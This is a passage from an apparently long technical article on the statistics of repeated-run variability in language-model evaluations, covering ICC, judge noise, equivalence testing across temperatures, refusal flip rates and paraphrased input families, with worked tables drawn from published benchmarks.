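Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute for repeated runs, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower temperature. In the same example, greedy decoding would turn every p into 0 or 1. The within-input variance of 1/6 would disappear, but the between-input variance would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, so a single run would be no more precise and repeats could no longer help. Wang saw this kind of shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. In comparisons between models, most of the noise was between questions at temperature 0.2 and within questions at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

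If the aim is to measure stability instead, two runs on each of many inputs are enough to estimate the average chance of disagreement, because the observed share of disagreements is an unbiased estimate. Identifying which inputs are unstable takes far more runs. An input that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of showing no failures in five runs, and an evaluator would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Five runs without a failure are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a p as high as 45%. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the standard formula gives an error of zero when all the runs agree, although such agreement does not prove that p is 0 or 1.

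### The ICC of agents on GAIA and FRAMES

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC of several models on two benchmarks. GAIA sets an assistant research and reasoning tasks at three levels of difficulty. FRAMES requires it to find facts in several documents and combine them. Most of the models answered each question 64 times. The team used all 165 GAIA questions for its main comparison, but only 50 of the 824 in FRAMES because of the cost. GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, had these results:

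| Test | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| GAIA Level 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| GAIA Level 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 77.3% | 0.50 |

These systems are closer to model C than to A or B. The six other entries on FRAMES had ICCs between 0.62 and 0.71. Both models are old, so the exact values matter less than the pattern. GPT-5 was more accurate on every test, but its ICC was higher only on GAIA.

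A model with a higher ICC can also have more disagreement between runs, so the ICC can mislead as a measure of consistency. Mustahsan and colleagues use it this way, and describe an ICC below 0.5 as poor reliability. By the formula for disagreement, two runs of GPT-4o on Level 3 would disagree on about 9% of questions, and two runs of GPT-5 on about 18%, even though GPT-5 has twice the ICC. GPT-4o failed so often that its results varied little, and rerunning accounted for most of that variation. The ICC describes how the variance divides, so a report should give the failure rate and the disagreement rate next to it.

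The estimated ICC fell as the number of runs grew. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it was 0.43 with two runs, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 runs on Levels 1 and 2, and after about 32 on Level 3. Their formula for the between-question variance leaves out the correction for a small number of runs. Based on the 64-run results, this omission alone would produce an ICC of about 0.48 with two runs and 0.35 with eight, so it accounts for most of the decline. An evaluator who applies the correction should need fewer runs, although any estimate for Level 3 will be noisy because it has only 26 questions.

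The team counted any run that took longer than 120 seconds as a wrong answer. This reflects what a user would experience, but a slow server can then make an agent look inconsistent. The paper also recommends an error formula that treats every run as a separate question, but its published intervals are much wider than that formula would give. They match the correct calculation, which uses each question's average.

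### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can subtract their scores question by question. This paired comparison removes much of the between-input variance, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions.

Suppose a developer changes the standing instructions for model C, and the change has no effect on any input. If the old and new versions each run once on a separate set of 100 inputs, the difference between their failure rates has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If both versions run on the same 100 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 3.2 points, because only the within-input variance remains. Running each version five times per input reduces it further to 1.4 points, compared with 4.9 points for five runs on separate inputs.

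Wang found gains of this size on real tests. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. For typical pairs of models with about 50% accuracy, these are the smallest differences that would count as statistically significant:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 2 to 4 points |

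Across many benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. This is compatible with the ICCs above 0.5 on GAIA and FRAMES, where most of the variance lies between questions, because those figures describe one model at a time. Subtracting the scores of two similar models cancels most of the variation they share. Most of the remaining noise comes from rerunning the models, and averaging over repeated runs can reduce it. Wang's data cover only correct and incorrect answers, so the balance could be different for refusals or other failures.

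### Separating the judge from the model

The calculations so far assume that the labels are right. But the judge is often another language model, which may label the same response differently each time. Labelling errors can then be mistaken for instability in the model being tested, as they were in Kadadekar's batching tests.

If a judge mislabels 5% of model A's responses at random, A's measured failure rate rises to 23%, two runs appear to disagree on 9.5% of inputs, and the ICC falls to 0.73. These measurements would make A look very much like C, even though A's decisions never change.

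To find the source, the evaluator keeps the responses fixed and has the judge label them again. In this example, two labels of the same response would also disagree 9.5% of the time, so all the apparent instability comes from the judge. In general, the within-input variance is the sum of a judge part and a model part:

judge's part = ½ × (disagreement between two labels of the same response)

model's part = ½ × (disagreement between labels of two different responses to the same input) − judge's part

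Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, used this kind of design to test three chat products on questions about office documents. They collected three sets of responses from each product and graded every set three times. The standard deviation between sets of responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the standard deviation between gradings. They conclude that extra money is better spent on new responses than on regrading. This makes sense because each new response also gets a new grade. But each of their grades was a majority vote of three models, and a single judge may be much noisier. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same responses 50 times, and 45% of the variance in the scores came from the repeated scoring. An evaluator should therefore regrade at least a sample of responses to measure how much their own judge's grades vary.

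Another check takes less work and uses inputs for which the model produces exactly the same text in every run at temperature 0. If the judge gives those identical texts different labels, the difference cannot come from the model. *The Instability of Safety* uses this method to set a minimum for the judge's share of the flips. The true share may be higher, because the judge may also be inconsistent on responses that differ slightly in wording. The same paper warns against keeping only the responses on which two judges agree, because this can discard borderline responses that the model really did produce and keep errors that both judges share.

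Relabelling with the same judge cannot detect a mistake that the judge makes every time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, had one judge score the same texts repeatedly, and 94% of the scores were identical, but a second judge agreed with the first only moderately. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge. Lowering the judge's temperature doesn't solve this. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that at temperature 0 the judges repeated their own scores more closely but remained about as harsh or lenient as before. The paper concludes that repeated scoring "sharpens a biased estimate". To find such errors, the evaluator needs a different judge or a sample of careful human labels.

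## Does the failure rate hold across seeds and temperatures?

On a large test set, a model's failure rate usually changes little from one seed to the next, because some inputs switch from success to failure while others switch from failure to success. Temperature can have a larger effect because it changes the probabilities of failure. Some models, but not all, have almost the same failure rate at every temperature researchers have tried, so an evaluator has to test each model.

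### How to test whether a rate is stable

The evaluator runs the same inputs at several temperatures, with several seeds at each. For example, four temperatures with five seeds each give 20 responses to every input. The spread between seeds at one temperature shows how much the failure rate varies by chance. A difference between temperatures is evidence that temperature affects the failure rate only if it is larger than chance variation can explain.

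Before collecting results, the evaluator should also choose an equivalence margin, which is the largest change in the failure rate that would make no practical difference. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points. The evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference in failure rate between two temperatures, and calls the rates equivalent if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, because it separately rules out a rise and a fall of 2 points or more, each at the 5% level.

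An ordinary significance test can't replace this procedure, because it tests for a difference and may miss even a large one when the sample is small. Suppose a higher temperature raises model C's failure rate from 20% to 25%, and the evaluator runs 100 inputs once at each temperature. The measured difference has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the test would miss the change roughly two times in three.

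*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 Chat, when asked to rate a pseudo-scientific claim, refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round of testing and in 3 of 20 in a later round. The difference is not statistically significant, but a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 40 percentage points to a rise of 10. The results are therefore compatible with either an unchanged refusal rate or one that fell by more than half.

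Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of inputs an equivalence test needs. With one number corrected, it is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²

Here d is the share of inputs on which the two runs disagree and m is the margin. The formula gives an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true difference is zero. Singh has 0.842 in place of 1.282, which lowers that chance to about 60%, because the measured difference has to stay clear of both ends of the margin. Singh compares compressed models with their originals, but the formula works for any two configurations that run on the same inputs. If temperature has no effect on p, models B and C would need about this many inputs, with one run at each temperature:

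| Model | Two runs disagree | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 32% | 1,100 | 6,850 | 27,400 |
| C | 10% | 340 | 2,140 | 8,560 |

Repeated runs reduce the number of inputs needed. With five runs per input at each temperature, C would need about 430 inputs for a margin of 2 points. It would need more if temperature raised p on some inputs and lowered it on others, because the result would then depend more on which inputs the evaluator picked.

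The right margin depends on how much a change would matter. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the two groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart, so a difference of 5 within a group would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. The same margin would be far too wide for a rare failure, since a rise from 1% to 5% would count as no change. Many published claims of equivalence have no margin. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found no margin declared in advance for any of them.

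*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether five recent models performed equivalently at temperature 0 and at their default temperatures, using 600 grammar questions and 600 translations in six languages. A model passed if the whole interval for the difference between its two scores was within 5 points on a 100-point scale. Four of the five models passed on each task. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed on grammar, where its accuracy was 3.4 points lower at the default temperature (interval 0.2 to 6.5 points lower). Grok 4.3 passed on translation, although its score was clearly lower at the default temperature, by 3.3 points (interval 2.0 to 4.6 points lower).

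Whether a model passed also depended on the measure. Qwen 3.6 Max passed on grammar when measured by accuracy, but not when measured by the correlation between its judgments and the correct ones. The researchers also warn that 100 questions in a single language are too few for a test with this margin.

### Refusals in four small models

Erik Larsen used a grid of temperatures and seeds to study refusals in *The Instability of Safety*, which he revised in October 2026. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each. This produced 70,080 responses, which a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled as refusing, partly complying or complying. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed at least once:

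| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The paper's headline figure, that 18–28% of requests flip, comes from pooling runs across temperatures. For every model, the pooled flip rate is higher than the rate at any single temperature, because it covers more runs and includes flips between temperatures, which don't occur in a product with a fixed temperature. The average flip rate across the four models is 24.9% when pooled, 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

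Larsen does not report the failure rate seed by seed, but the flip rates limit how much it can have moved. Suppose that only full compliance counts as a failure. When five yes-or-no outcomes are not all the same, between 40% and 60% of the pairs among them disagree. So even if every one of Llama's flips at temperature 1.0 involved full compliance, two runs would disagree on at most about 14% of requests. With 876 requests, the failure rate would then have a standard deviation of no more than about 0.9 points between seeds. Nearly a quarter of the requests can flip while the rate stays within a point or two. (This assumes that failures on different requests are independent. Larsen used the same five seeds for every request, which could make the rate vary more.)

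The rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0 (3.0%), where labels were also least stable on average. Larsen suggests that the models may simply have produced less coherent text at that setting. The paper has no equivalence test, so it doesn't establish whether the rate holds across temperatures. It does show that a configuration can have both fewer failures and less stable decisions.

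For Llama, Larsen also measured how often one response matched the majority label, this time with a larger Llama model as the judge. When the majority came from a single temperature, agreement fell from 98.7% at the lowest temperature to 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at the highest. Agreement with the majority of all 20 responses was 92.5%. Taking the majority of three seeds raised agreement to 97.4% at temperature 0.3 but only to 94.8% at 1.0. These figures are somewhat too high because the response being checked counts toward the majority. If two labels were equally likely, a response would match the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time, but would match another response only 50% of the time.

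Some of the flips occur because the judge labels identical responses differently. At temperature 0, Llama produced identical text with all five seeds for 643 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to 1 of them. For Qwen 2.5 it did so for 9 of 154, or 5.8%. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 are therefore judge errors. If the 5.8% applied to all 876 requests, the judge would account for about 51 of the 81. Across all temperatures, the judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses. An evaluator who had measured this rate only on Llama would have badly underestimated it for Qwen 2.5.

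The average pooled flip rate also depends on how the middle label, partial compliance, is counted. The rate falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. An evaluator who is only concerned about full compliance would therefore see less than half of the headline instability.

Stability also varied by category, with copyright requests the least stable and self-harm requests the most stable. The paper's counts of unstable requests in three categories add up to more than the highest total it reports for any model, so its ranking of the categories is more useful than its percentages.

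Other studies have found fewer flips. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), repeated greedy runs changed 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal labels, and the changes nearly cancelled out in the overall results. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite decide whether to approve or remove items under written rules, running each of 100 contested cases 1,000 times at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0.1, the model approved 84 cases and removed 16, with no flips in 100,000 decisions, which is exactly how model A would behave. In half of the cases, the model's stated reasoning was unstable even though its decision never changed.

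### Few prompts, many repeats

Larsen's five seeds were enough to detect instability across many requests but too few to estimate p accurately for any one of them. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used far fewer prompts, with five from each of 18 risk categories. Each of the 90 prompts ran 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. If a prompt never fails in 100 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its p is about 3%, compared with 45% after five runs without a failure.

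The failure rate was roughly steady across the three temperatures for GPT-4o, Gemma 3N E4B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For GPT-OSS 20B, it fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of that drop must have come from fewer gibberish responses, which counted as failures and made up 6.1% of the model's responses at temperature 0. Harmful responses and missing refusals together made up only 1.7%, so better refusals could account for at most 1.7 percentage points of the drop. A combined failure rate can hide changes in each kind of failure, so evaluators should test each kind separately.

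Broadwater argues that repeated sampling reveals risk that ordinary benchmarks miss. With three runs per prompt at temperature 0, Gemma and GPT-OSS scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 runs, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. But more runs make the estimate more precise without changing the expected rate. Converting the labels from the 100 runs to the benchmark's scale, where a missing refusal loses half a point, gives scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Chance is very unlikely to explain gaps this large, so the two parts of the study must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the judge applied the scale. Repetition does reveal which prompts fail occasionally, and Broadwater found failures in many categories that had shown none after three runs.

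The design is less suited to estimating how often a model fails on a wider range of requests. If most of the variance lies between prompts, 90 prompts leave a standard error of up to 4 percentage points for a model that fails 19.5% of the time, however often the evaluator repeats them. Changing the prompts affected the failure rate much more than changing the temperature did. In an earlier round with different prompts, Gemma failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1.0.

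### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Agents take many steps to complete a task, so small differences have more time to grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus tested agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems whose solutions have to pass automated tests. They used three models and two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The scaffolds were nano-agent, a minimal one they designed themselves, and R2E-Gym, which has more features. They ran every combination ten times at the developers' suggested temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for 60,000 attempts in total.

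The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the twelve configurations, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a researcher would need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. A reported gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs may therefore be noise.

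This table gives the average success rates. The 90% intervals follow from the published means and standard deviations, and apply only to these 500 tasks.

| Model and scaffold | Suggested temperature | Success at that temperature | Success at 0 | Change at 0, in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 20.4% | −11.0 (−11.8 to −10.2) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 19.2% | −15.2 (−16.4 to −14.0) |
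| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 63.8% | +0.3 (−0.8 to +1.4) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% | 35.4% | +0.5 (−0.7 to +1.7) |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% | 16.4% | 0.0 (−0.8 to +0.8) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 22.3% | −1.6 (−2.9 to −0.3) |

DeepSWE-preview solved far fewer tasks at temperature 0, whichever scaffold it used. Devstral-2's solve rate barely changed, and its intervals would fit within a margin of 2 points. Qwen3-32B's interval would also fit within that margin on nano-agent, but not on R2E-Gym. The researchers did not choose a margin in advance, so these comparisons are illustrations, not formal tests.

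Devstral-2's temperature changed only from 0.2 to 0, compared with 1.0 to 0 for DeepSWE-preview, so its results don't show that it is insensitive to temperature in general. Qwen3-32B is a better example of a steady rate, since its success rate on nano-agent was the same at 0.6 and at 0.

Temperature 0 did not make the scores more repeatable. The standard deviation did not fall in any of the six pairs, and for Qwen3-32B on nano-agent it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that variation increased. Numerical differences can still make two runs diverge at temperature 0, and they do so early. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0, in runs that can last for thousands of tokens.

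In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to part of Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

### How much of the agents' variation comes from reruns

The published results are also enough to estimate where these agents fall between models A and B. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, the average success rate was 34.4%. The agent solved 15.5% of tasks in all of five attempts (pass^5) and 52.9% in at least one of five (pass@5). The two extreme cases would have looked very different:

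| | Pass^5 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task equally likely to succeed, like model B | 0.5% | 88% |
| Every outcome fixed, like model A | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Measured | 15.5% | 52.9% |

The spread between runs gives a first estimate of the ICC. The standard deviation of 1.5 points comes from repeating the same 500 tasks, so the within-input variance is 0.015² × 500 = 0.11. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23, which gives an ICC of about 0.5. This estimate is very imprecise because a standard deviation from ten runs could easily be off by a third, so the ICC could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.76.

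The pass figures narrow the range considerably. Subtracting one from the other shows that 37.4% of tasks flipped over five attempts. As with Larsen's seeds, between 40% and 60% of the pairs of attempts on those tasks must disagree, so two runs disagree on between 15% and 22% of all tasks. Sampling error aside, the ICC is therefore between 0.50 and 0.67, whatever the distribution of p. The same calculation for Devstral-2 on nano-agent at temperature 0.2 gives a range of 0.65 to 0.77.

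Both agents resemble model C. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview typically differ by only about ten tasks in total score, but their outcomes differ on 75 to 112 individual tasks. A developer who saw only the scores would have little reason to suspect that so many results had changed.

### Frontier models without a temperature setting

Many of the strongest models don't let users set the temperature, so their failure rates can't be compared across temperatures. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) found that 33 of 205 models offered no control over temperature, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward. Another 25 did not accept a seed. Some services ignore the temperature setting without returning an error. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, dropped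 the temperature from a request to an OpenAI reasoning model and returned a normal answer.

An evaluator can therefore believe that a test ran at temperature 0 when it did not. Burkert and colleagues omit the temperature setting for models that reject it, but still record the result under temperature 0. One of their five models was GPT-5.4, which Dai and Fan list as rejecting the setting. If GPT-5.4 also rejected it in this test, the 0.1-point difference on grammar shows only that two sets of runs at the same default temperature agree.

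Rerunning such a model is still possible. Dai and Fan asked models to count identical items in a list and estimated the length beyond which a model gets the count wrong more often than right. They repeated the test five times on ten models, asking about a range of lengths around that limit. This table shows four of them:

| Model | Estimated limits in five tests | Lengths at which outcomes differed between tests |
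|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 328 to 341 items | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 159 to 179 items | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 to 114 items | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, at temperature 0 | 370 to 424 items | 17% |

The limits were fairly stable, although many individual answers were not. The flip rates are high partly because the tests concentrated on lengths close to each model's limit. In tests that started from short lists, the limits varied more, and the limit from a single test could differ from the others by 20–30%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the ten models that accepted temperature 0, yet its limits varied the most.

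Refusals by frontier models can be much steadier. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested successive versions of Claude Opus on 141 prompts about biological research, running each prompt five times. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 gave different outcomes in 6 of 703 matched trials, or 0.9%. Two models are expected to disagree with each other at least as often as reruns of each model disagree on average, so both versions must also have been very consistent across reruns. Version 4.7 began to refuse 23 more prompts, and the outcome changed in nearly all of the repeated trials on those prompts. An evaluator could not have predicted this from a stable refusal rate across hundreds of reruns of version 4.6.

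*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected responses from 13 models twice. On the 138 queries that appeared both times, refusal rates differed by an average of 3.04 percentage points, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.975. The correlation shows that the overall pattern was preserved, but it doesn't test whether the rates were equivalent. If two runs disagreed on a fifth of the queries, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 3 points. If they disagreed on fewer, some of the difference would reflect real changes in the rates.

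The percentages from small models are therefore a poor guide to current frontier models. Larsen makes no claim about models above 12 billion parameters, and he found flip rates of 12–24% at temperature 1.0, while Claude Opus's refusals are nearly fixed. But a model of any size can have a steady rate while its individual decisions vary.

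## Inputs that differ only on the surface

People with the same problem rarely type the same words, so rerunning one exact prompt measures only part of the instability users encounter. To measure the rest, an evaluator writes several versions of each request, checks that they all call for the same decision, and runs every version.

### How to build an input family

The evaluator starts with one input and changes something that should not matter:

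| Change | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "factually correct" becomes "accurate" | The new words may set a slightly different standard |
| Format | Options (1) and (2) instead of A and B | The grader may not recognize a correct answer |
| Names | Maria becomes Ahmed | The name may carry information |
| Numbers | "index 1 to index 8" becomes "index 100 to index 200" | The right answer changes, and the difficulty may too |
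| Order | The same options in reverse | The letter of the right option changes |

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), an early benchmark of this kind, changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. New numbers usually change the right answer, but a model that can solve one version of a problem should be able to solve them all. The evaluator therefore compares the labels "correct" and "incorrect" across versions rather than the answers themselves.

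### How to check that the right decision stays the same

A small edit can change what the model ought to do. "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" and the same question about a toddler differ by one word, but giving both the same answer would be a dangerous mistake. If an evaluator counted the two questions as surface variants, a model that correctly answered them differently would look unstable.

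A program can catch some of these errors. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests how language models that act as judges respond to reworded instructions. Its software checks that both instructions in a pair require the same set of labels, that "yes" means the same thing in both, that both use the task's vocabulary, and that they are not near-copies. In an earlier version of the benchmark, one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the measured disagreement for every judge.

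These checks cannot show that two instructions ask for the same judgement, and Bellibatlu and colleagues did not have anyone independent rate their 40 pairs. People can check this. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson at Imperial College London asked two experienced programmers to solve one example of each of their 60 question templates. The team investigated every case where a programmer's solution disagreed with the automatic tests, and as a result reworded 10 templates and corrected the tests in 10 cases. Without these changes, some errors in the benchmark would have been counted as model failures.

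When there are thousands of inputs, the evaluator can check a sample. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had a language model review 100 examples of each type of change on each benchmark. Three experts also labelled 35 examples each time for the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words. In 99.8% of the cases, the changed question still contained everything needed to reach the original answer.

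A similarity score is a poor substitute for these checks. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found almost no relationship between how similar two judging instructions were in meaning and how closely the resulting scores agreed (correlation −0.11, not statistically significant).

It isn't clear that a model should give the same answer to every version of a question about opinion. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people answer paraphrased questions about values consistently about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models tested did so 100% of the time. An evaluator who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents would count that consistency as an error.

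### Splitting the variance into three levels

The earlier split had two parts, within-input and between-input variance. With families, the between-input part divides again. Write q for the average of p over the variants in one family. Then:

μ(1 − μ) = Var(q) + E[variance of p within a family] + E[p(1 − p)]

The first term, between-family variance, arises because some requests are harder than others. The second, between-variant variance, arises because some wordings of a request are worse than others. The third, within-input variance, is the variation across reruns of the exact same string.

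Suppose again that the 100 inputs are 20 requests in five wordings each. For models A and C, the failures can be distributed across the requests in different ways. In the concentrated version of C, two requests always fail in all five wordings, and four are unstable in all five. In the spread-out version, every request has one unstable wording, and ten also have one wording that always fails. The last column gives the chance that two users get different outcomes when they send the same request, each in a randomly chosen wording.

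| Model | Between families | Between variants | Within input | Two runs of one string disagree | Two users disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all wordings of four requests | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| A, one wording of every request | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0% | 32% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 32% | 32% |
| C, concentrated | 0.11 | 0 | 0.05 | 10% | 10% |
| C, spread out | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10% | 30% |

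The last column is twice the sum of the between-variant and within-input variances. Rerunning exact strings would give identical results for the two versions of C, but users of the second version would see three times as much disagreement.

The evaluator estimates the within-input part as before. With V variants per family and K runs of each string, the other two parts are:

between variants = average variance of p̂ within a family − within input / K

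between families = variance of the family averages − between variants / V − within input / (VK)

These formulas treat the variants as a random sample of all the ways to phrase a request, and they divide by one less than the number of values when computing each variance. For the second version of A, they give 0.20 between variants and −0.04 between families. The second estimate is negative because exactly one failure in every set of five would be unlikely in a random sample. If the five wordings are the whole family, the values in the table are correct.

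With F families, the variance of the measured failure rate is:

(between families + between variants / V + within input / (VK)) / F

To estimate a family's failure rate from a fixed number of responses, running five wordings once each is at least as good as running one wording five times. But single runs can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of rerunning. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question once, so they describe their estimate of the variance due to wording as an upper bound.

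Bellibatlu and colleagues used about the smallest design that can separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. Each judge evaluates each item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instruction. If judgments differ more often between wordings than between runs of the same wording, the extra disagreement comes from the wording. For yes-or-no labels, half of this extra disagreement equals the between-variant variance.

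### One bad wording in five

The second row of the table describes a model that is completely repeatable but still unpredictable to most people who deal with it. Suppose the model uses greedy decoding on software that always adds numbers in the same order, and that it fails on exactly one of the five wordings in every family. An evaluator who reruns the 100 strings gets the same 20 failures every time, so the flip rate is 0 and the ICC is 1.

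Suppose an operator knows that the next customer will ask to cancel a subscription, but not how they will phrase it. The operator can only say that the request has a one-in-five chance of failing. If every request comes from a new family and users choose wordings at random, nobody can distinguish this model from model B by outcomes alone, because the random choice of wording affects outcomes in the same way as B's random seed.

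The two models differ once somebody sees the text. With A, an evaluator who has already run a string knows what its outcome will be. Users would also notice a difference after a failure. With A, resending the same words never helps, but rephrasing always does. With B, either has an 80% chance of success.

The steady 20% failure rate also depends on how many customers use the bad wording. If a new help page led 60% of them to use it, the rate would rise to 60% without any change in the model.

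The operator's options depend on whether the bad wording follows a pattern. If it is always the politest version, the operator could rewrite polite requests before they reach the model, but no such rule exists if it is a different version in every family. To find out whether there is a pattern, the evaluator has to run every template on every item. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran only two of their five templates on each item, so a difference between templates could come from the items each template was run on, and they make no claim about which template is best. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found no wording that was consistently best, which is closer to the case without a rule.

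### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested current models on both reruns and variants of questions. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

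The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the exam's main measure, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Faisal reports that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 answers. If errors were independent and equally likely everywhere, a model with 97% accuracy would pass 0.97^16, or 61%, of the families. Raising 0.97 to the fifth power gives 0.86, but this doesn't explain the drop because it counts only five answers per family.

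The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. Its result lies between the two extremes:

| | Families passed |
|---|---|
| All errors independent | 70% |
| Measured | 92.4% |
| Every error part of a family that always fails | 97.8% |

Astra's errors must cluster in a few families. About 2.2% of its answers were wrong and about 7.6% of the families failed, so a failed family had between four and five errors on average among its 16 answers. If the errors were independent, the average would have been 1.2 per failed family.

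The family score does not separate the effect of variants from the effect of reruns. Four errors in 16 could mean that the model gets one of the four questions wrong every time, or gets each of them wrong a quarter of the time. Kelly and colleagues also define a score that requires four correct answers to a single question, without its variants. Comparing the two scores gives some idea of how much the variants add, but separating the two effects fully would require the outcome of every answer.

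These figures don't estimate how often the models fail on ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. People also got some of the original questions wrong. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though a question entered the final set only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly.

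The uncertainty is also larger than it would be for 544 independent questions, because the family is the unit of analysis. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) notes that the researchers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole families. With 136 families, Astra's 92.4% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

### Question neighbourhoods in code generation

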